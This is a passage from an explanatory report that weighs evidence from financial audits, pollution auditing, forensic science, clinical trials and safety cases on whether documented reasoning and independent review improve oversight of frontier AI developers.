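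Their search ended in November 2024, so it missed every review described above. More than a third of the documents concerned healthcare, and only 29.3% dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems. The count is therefore better evidence about AI auditing in general than about the companies that build the most powerful models. Counting published papers may also underestimate how much auditing happens, because firms that audit clients in confidence have little reason to publish their work.

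### What happened when a city required audits

New York City already requires audits of a much simpler kind of AI. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. The auditor compares how often a tool favours people of each sex and ethnic group. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

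For *Null Compliance*, published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices from 13, under 5% in both cases. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, has decided that it doesn't apply, or uses no such tool. The researchers call this situation "null compliance".

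In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department mostly waited for complaints and received very few, understandably, since rejected applicants usually don't know that software was involved.

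A law on frontier AI developers should avoid some of this, because there are only a few such companies and their size and computing power make it fairly easy to establish which ones the law covers. But the enforcement problem could be just as bad, because the public is even less able to notice a skipped safety test than a biased hiring tool. The Comptroller's audit is also the only case here in which a second reviewer rechecked a first reviewer's work. Even if only half of the 17 potential cases turned out to be real, the first check missed most of the real ones.

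## Do records, reasons and audits make judgments more accurate in other fields?

No controlled study has tested whether these practices make AI safety judgments more accurate. Researchers have run such studies in other fields, and one of the clearest examined factory pollution in India.

### Changing who hires the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to send the regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits. In the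 second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the colleges.

Audits under the usual system were very inaccurate. Auditors reported that about 85% of readings were within the legal limit, but repeat measurements found that only 56% were. Auditors also reported 37% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while repeat measurements found only 10% in that range. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although an honest one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

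The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the drop wasn't simply due to the new system attracting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, although the researchers believed those readings were genuine. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. This pattern makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for the worst polluters.

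Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, an assigned auditor who is paid too little to take samples still has a reason to invent them. India has since adopted random assignment of auditors nationally and an agency to oversee them, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

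The experiment is good evidence for the proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common fund, but the effect may not be the same size in AI evaluation. An engineering college could measure the same chimney and get close to the true answer. In the hypothetical case, an outsider could repeat 60 of the developer's 300 attempts and would probably catch fabricated results. But if the tasks were badly chosen, she would get the same misleading zero. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign and a regulator that punished bad results, while AI has few evaluators and, in most places, no comparable regulator.

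### Inspecting the auditors' work

Financial auditors already work under many of the rules that reformers want for AI, yet inspectors still find serious failures in many audits. IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) collects results from audit regulators in 52 jurisdictions for the six largest audit networks. In 35% of the inspected audits of listed companies, the auditor had seriously failed to meet at least one requirement of the auditing standards. The rate fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022 before rising again.

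A finding means that the auditor didn't do the work properly, but the company's accounts may still be correct. Regulators tend to inspect riskier audits, so the rate of findings across all audits may be lower.

The American results have recently looked much better. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion:

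| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) suggests that the inspectors may instead have become more lenient. The combined rate for the four largest firms fell from 20% to 8%, although the earlier trend pointed to between 14% and 17%. In the meantime, the Securities and Exchange Commission had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post acknowledges that this explanation is speculation, but Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's penalties fell by half in 2025,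 which is consistent with it.

An AI inspectorate would have the same problem, because outsiders can't tell from the failure rate whether audits have improved or inspections have become more lenient. Each year, it could ask a second team to re-inspect a few old files, then publish how often the two teams disagreed.

Some evidence suggests that inspection itself improves audits. Several foreign governments used to stop the PCAOB from inspecting local firms that audited companies listed in America. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared those firms with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. Governments did not refuse access at random,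 so other differences between the countries may explain part of these results.

### Putting a name on the finding

Some regulators have tried a cheaper approach, requiring the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report or disclose her name. Researchers can't directly observe whether an audit was accurate, so they often use abnormal accruals as a proxy. These are the part of a company's reported profit that a statistical model can't explain, and a large figure may mean managers have manipulated the accounts.

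*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found that after Britain began requiring engagement partners to sign audit reports, abnormal accruals fell, auditors qualified their opinions more often, and audit fees rose. But *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner* found no substantial change in audit quality after the Netherlands introduced the same requirement.

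Studies of the American rule also disagree. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that both quality and fees rose in the first year. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What’s in a Name?*, used separate comparison groups, one of which consisted of companies that had named their partners before the rule. They couldn't detect a significant change in quality that was due to the rule. Their result deserves more weight, because a simple rise in the first year could have come from anything else that changed at the time. (Li also co-wrote the British study, so the disagreement isn't one between rival camps.)

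Named partners may also have become more cautious. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that after the rule, auditors issued more warnings that a client might fail, and more of those warnings were false alarms. An AI evaluator who has to sign her report might call a harmless model dangerous to protect herself. The extra caution may be worth the additional false alarms, but it isn't the same as greater accuracy.

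### When explaining yourself helps

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of psychological research, found that expecting to have to justify a judgment can reduce bias, have no effect on it or make it worse. People are most likely to think self-critically if they know they will be held accountable before they form an opinion. It also helps if they don't know what their audience believes, and if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy and is interested in how they reached the judgment.

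*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment in which people gave their views on controversial political issues. The effect of having to explain those views depended on whether people knew what their audience thought and whether they had already taken a position. Those who knew their audience's view shifted towards it, while those who didn't tended to consider more sides of the question. People who had taken a position before learning that they would have to explain it mostly looked for ways to defend it.

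AI developers often don't meet these conditions. An engineer usually knows that her managers hope to release the model, and she may write up her reasons after the decision. *Do the Right Thing* tested accountability on advertising professionals in a simulated meeting and found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information their colleagues would accept over the most accurate information. A developer could get more from a written justification by asking for it before the results are in and sending it to an outsider whose opinion the engineer can't guess.

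It also matters whether people are held accountable for their method or their results. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favour accountability for the method, but warns that this research has blind spots. In a later forecasting tournament, researchers randomly assigned more than 1,000 forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Those accountable for their results made more accurate forecasts than those accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge.

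A forecaster finds out within months whether she was right, but an evaluator who says a catastrophe is unlikely may never find out. Evaluators could still make predictions about smaller questions. In the invented case, each engineer could write down the probability that a specialist team would get the model to succeed within a week, and the developer could then hire the team to try. After 50 such predictions, readers would have some idea whose judgment to trust.

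Publishing reasons might also help, but the evidence is again mixed. Since 2013, auditors of large British companies have had to describe the main risks they found and how they dealt with them. *Impact of Auditor and Audit Committee Report Changes on Audit Quality* found that abnormal accruals fell after this and related changes. *Consequences of Adopting an Expanded Auditor's Report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2018) found no significant effect on audit quality.

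### Writing down the judgment first

Forensic science offers better evidence about the order of work. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron gave five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints each and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. In fact, each examiner had declared the same pair a match in a real case about five years earlier. This time, only one examiner declared a match, three said the prints didn't match, and one couldn't decide.

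Five examiners is a small sample, but other studies found similar effects. In *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2011), Dror and Hampikian gave a DNA sample from a rape case to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. The original analysts, who did know about it, had concluded that they could not exclude a suspect. One of the 17 agreed, four called the evidence inconclusive and 12 excluded the suspect. *Cognitive Bias Research in Forensic Science* (2019), a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, found that information about the suspect or the crime affected examiners' conclusions in nine of 11 studies. Knowledge of an earlier decision affected them in all four studies that tested it.

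One remedy is sequential unmasking. The examiner records the features of the crime-scene print before she sees the suspect's print. She may change her notes later, but the original notes stay in the file. *Changes in Latent Fingerprint Examiners' Markup Between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2015) shows why this is needed. In this experiment, 170 examiners marked a print before and after seeing the one to compare it with. When examiners declared a match, they had added or deleted features 90% of the time. Some of these changes were surely proper corrections. But in the one false match, the examiner had added nearly all the matching features after seeing the second print, and nobody could have known this without the earlier record.

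There is much more evidence that examiners are biased than that sequential unmasking makes real casework more accurate, though medicine provides some indirect support for the second claim. *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials With Binary Outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) analysed 21 trials in which two sets of assessors judged the same outcomes and only one set knew which treatment each patient had received. On average, the assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36%.

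AI evaluators could adopt this practice fairly easily. The specialist who re-marked 60 attempts in the invented case should record her verdicts before seeing the automated grader's. If possible, she also shouldn't know whether a transcript came from the new model or an older one that everyone considers safe.

Pre-registration applies the same idea to a whole study. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased Over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of treatments for heart disease. In 2000, researchers began having to register their main outcome in advance. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 later trials. Heart treatment had also improved, making further gains harder to find, but such a large fall suggests that researchers had previously been choosing their outcomes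 after seeing the data.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably touched a hot pipe.

BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod over the previous few years, with another defence company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork. BAE presented the job as finished when about 40% of the hazards were still open and about 30% were unclassified. QinetiQ supported the result without reading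 BAE's reports.

This is an alarming precedent for AI, because the Nimrod's safety case had a structured argument, written evidence and an outside adviser. But the inquiry covered one crash, so it doesn't measure how many crashes other safety cases have prevented. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and understandable to the people who operate the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe.

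Later assessments haven't settled whether safety cases work. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson complained that most papers on safety cases explain how to write one or give the author's opinion, without testing whether they are effective. She also argued that people who write safety cases should look for ways the system could be unsafe. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did this in their counter-cases.

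Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 ways of putting a number on confidence in a safety argument. For each one, they found examples where it gave an implausible answer. Reviewers therefore have reason to be suspicious of a claim of 97% certainty in a safety case.

The favourable evidence is mostly historical. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988, and it has had no offshore disaster on that scale since. But it also moved offshore safety to a different regulator and tightened other rules, and disasters of that size were already rare.

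### Does the paperwork become the goal?

Critics would say that the Nimrod case shows what usually happens when a regulator demands a document. Once staff know which document or score an inspector will check, they improve it and may neglect what it was supposed to measure. Brundage and colleagues support AI audits but warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Homewood and colleagues accept that an inaccurate compliance review could create a false sense of security.

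Surgical checklists are a useful test because hospitals have introduced very similar lists in very different ways. Before an operation, the team confirms details aloud, such as the patient's identity and allergies. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals around the world adopted a checklist. Ontario then required its hospitals to use one and report how often they did, and they reported very high use. But *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) found that complications barely changed across 101 hospitals and deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance.

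Staff ticking boxes without doing the checks is a plausible explanation for the disappointing result in Ontario, but the result may also reflect that its hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent and that the study covered only the first few months. A stronger experiment also favours checklists. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) reports that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% when a checklist was introduced in random order to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals. A checklist can evidently help when staff do what is on it, but a regulator can't easily tell from completed forms whether they have.

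The objection is therefore strongest against requirements that a company can meet with a document alone. Gujarat's auditors were filing reports before the experiment too, but they reported much more honestly once they no longer depended on the factories and somebody might repeat their measurements. An AI regulator could repeat a random sample of a developer's tests without warning. Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected from gaming, so that a developer can't prepare only for the questions it expects. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell an outsider about problems they haven't reported to senior management, so reviewers should also talk to staff.

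Even poor records can help investigators after an accident. Haddon-Cave was able to work out how the Nimrod safety case failed partly because BAE's reports still listed the hazards BAE had left open. Two years before the crash, anyone at QinetiQ who had read those reports could have seen that these hazards were still open.
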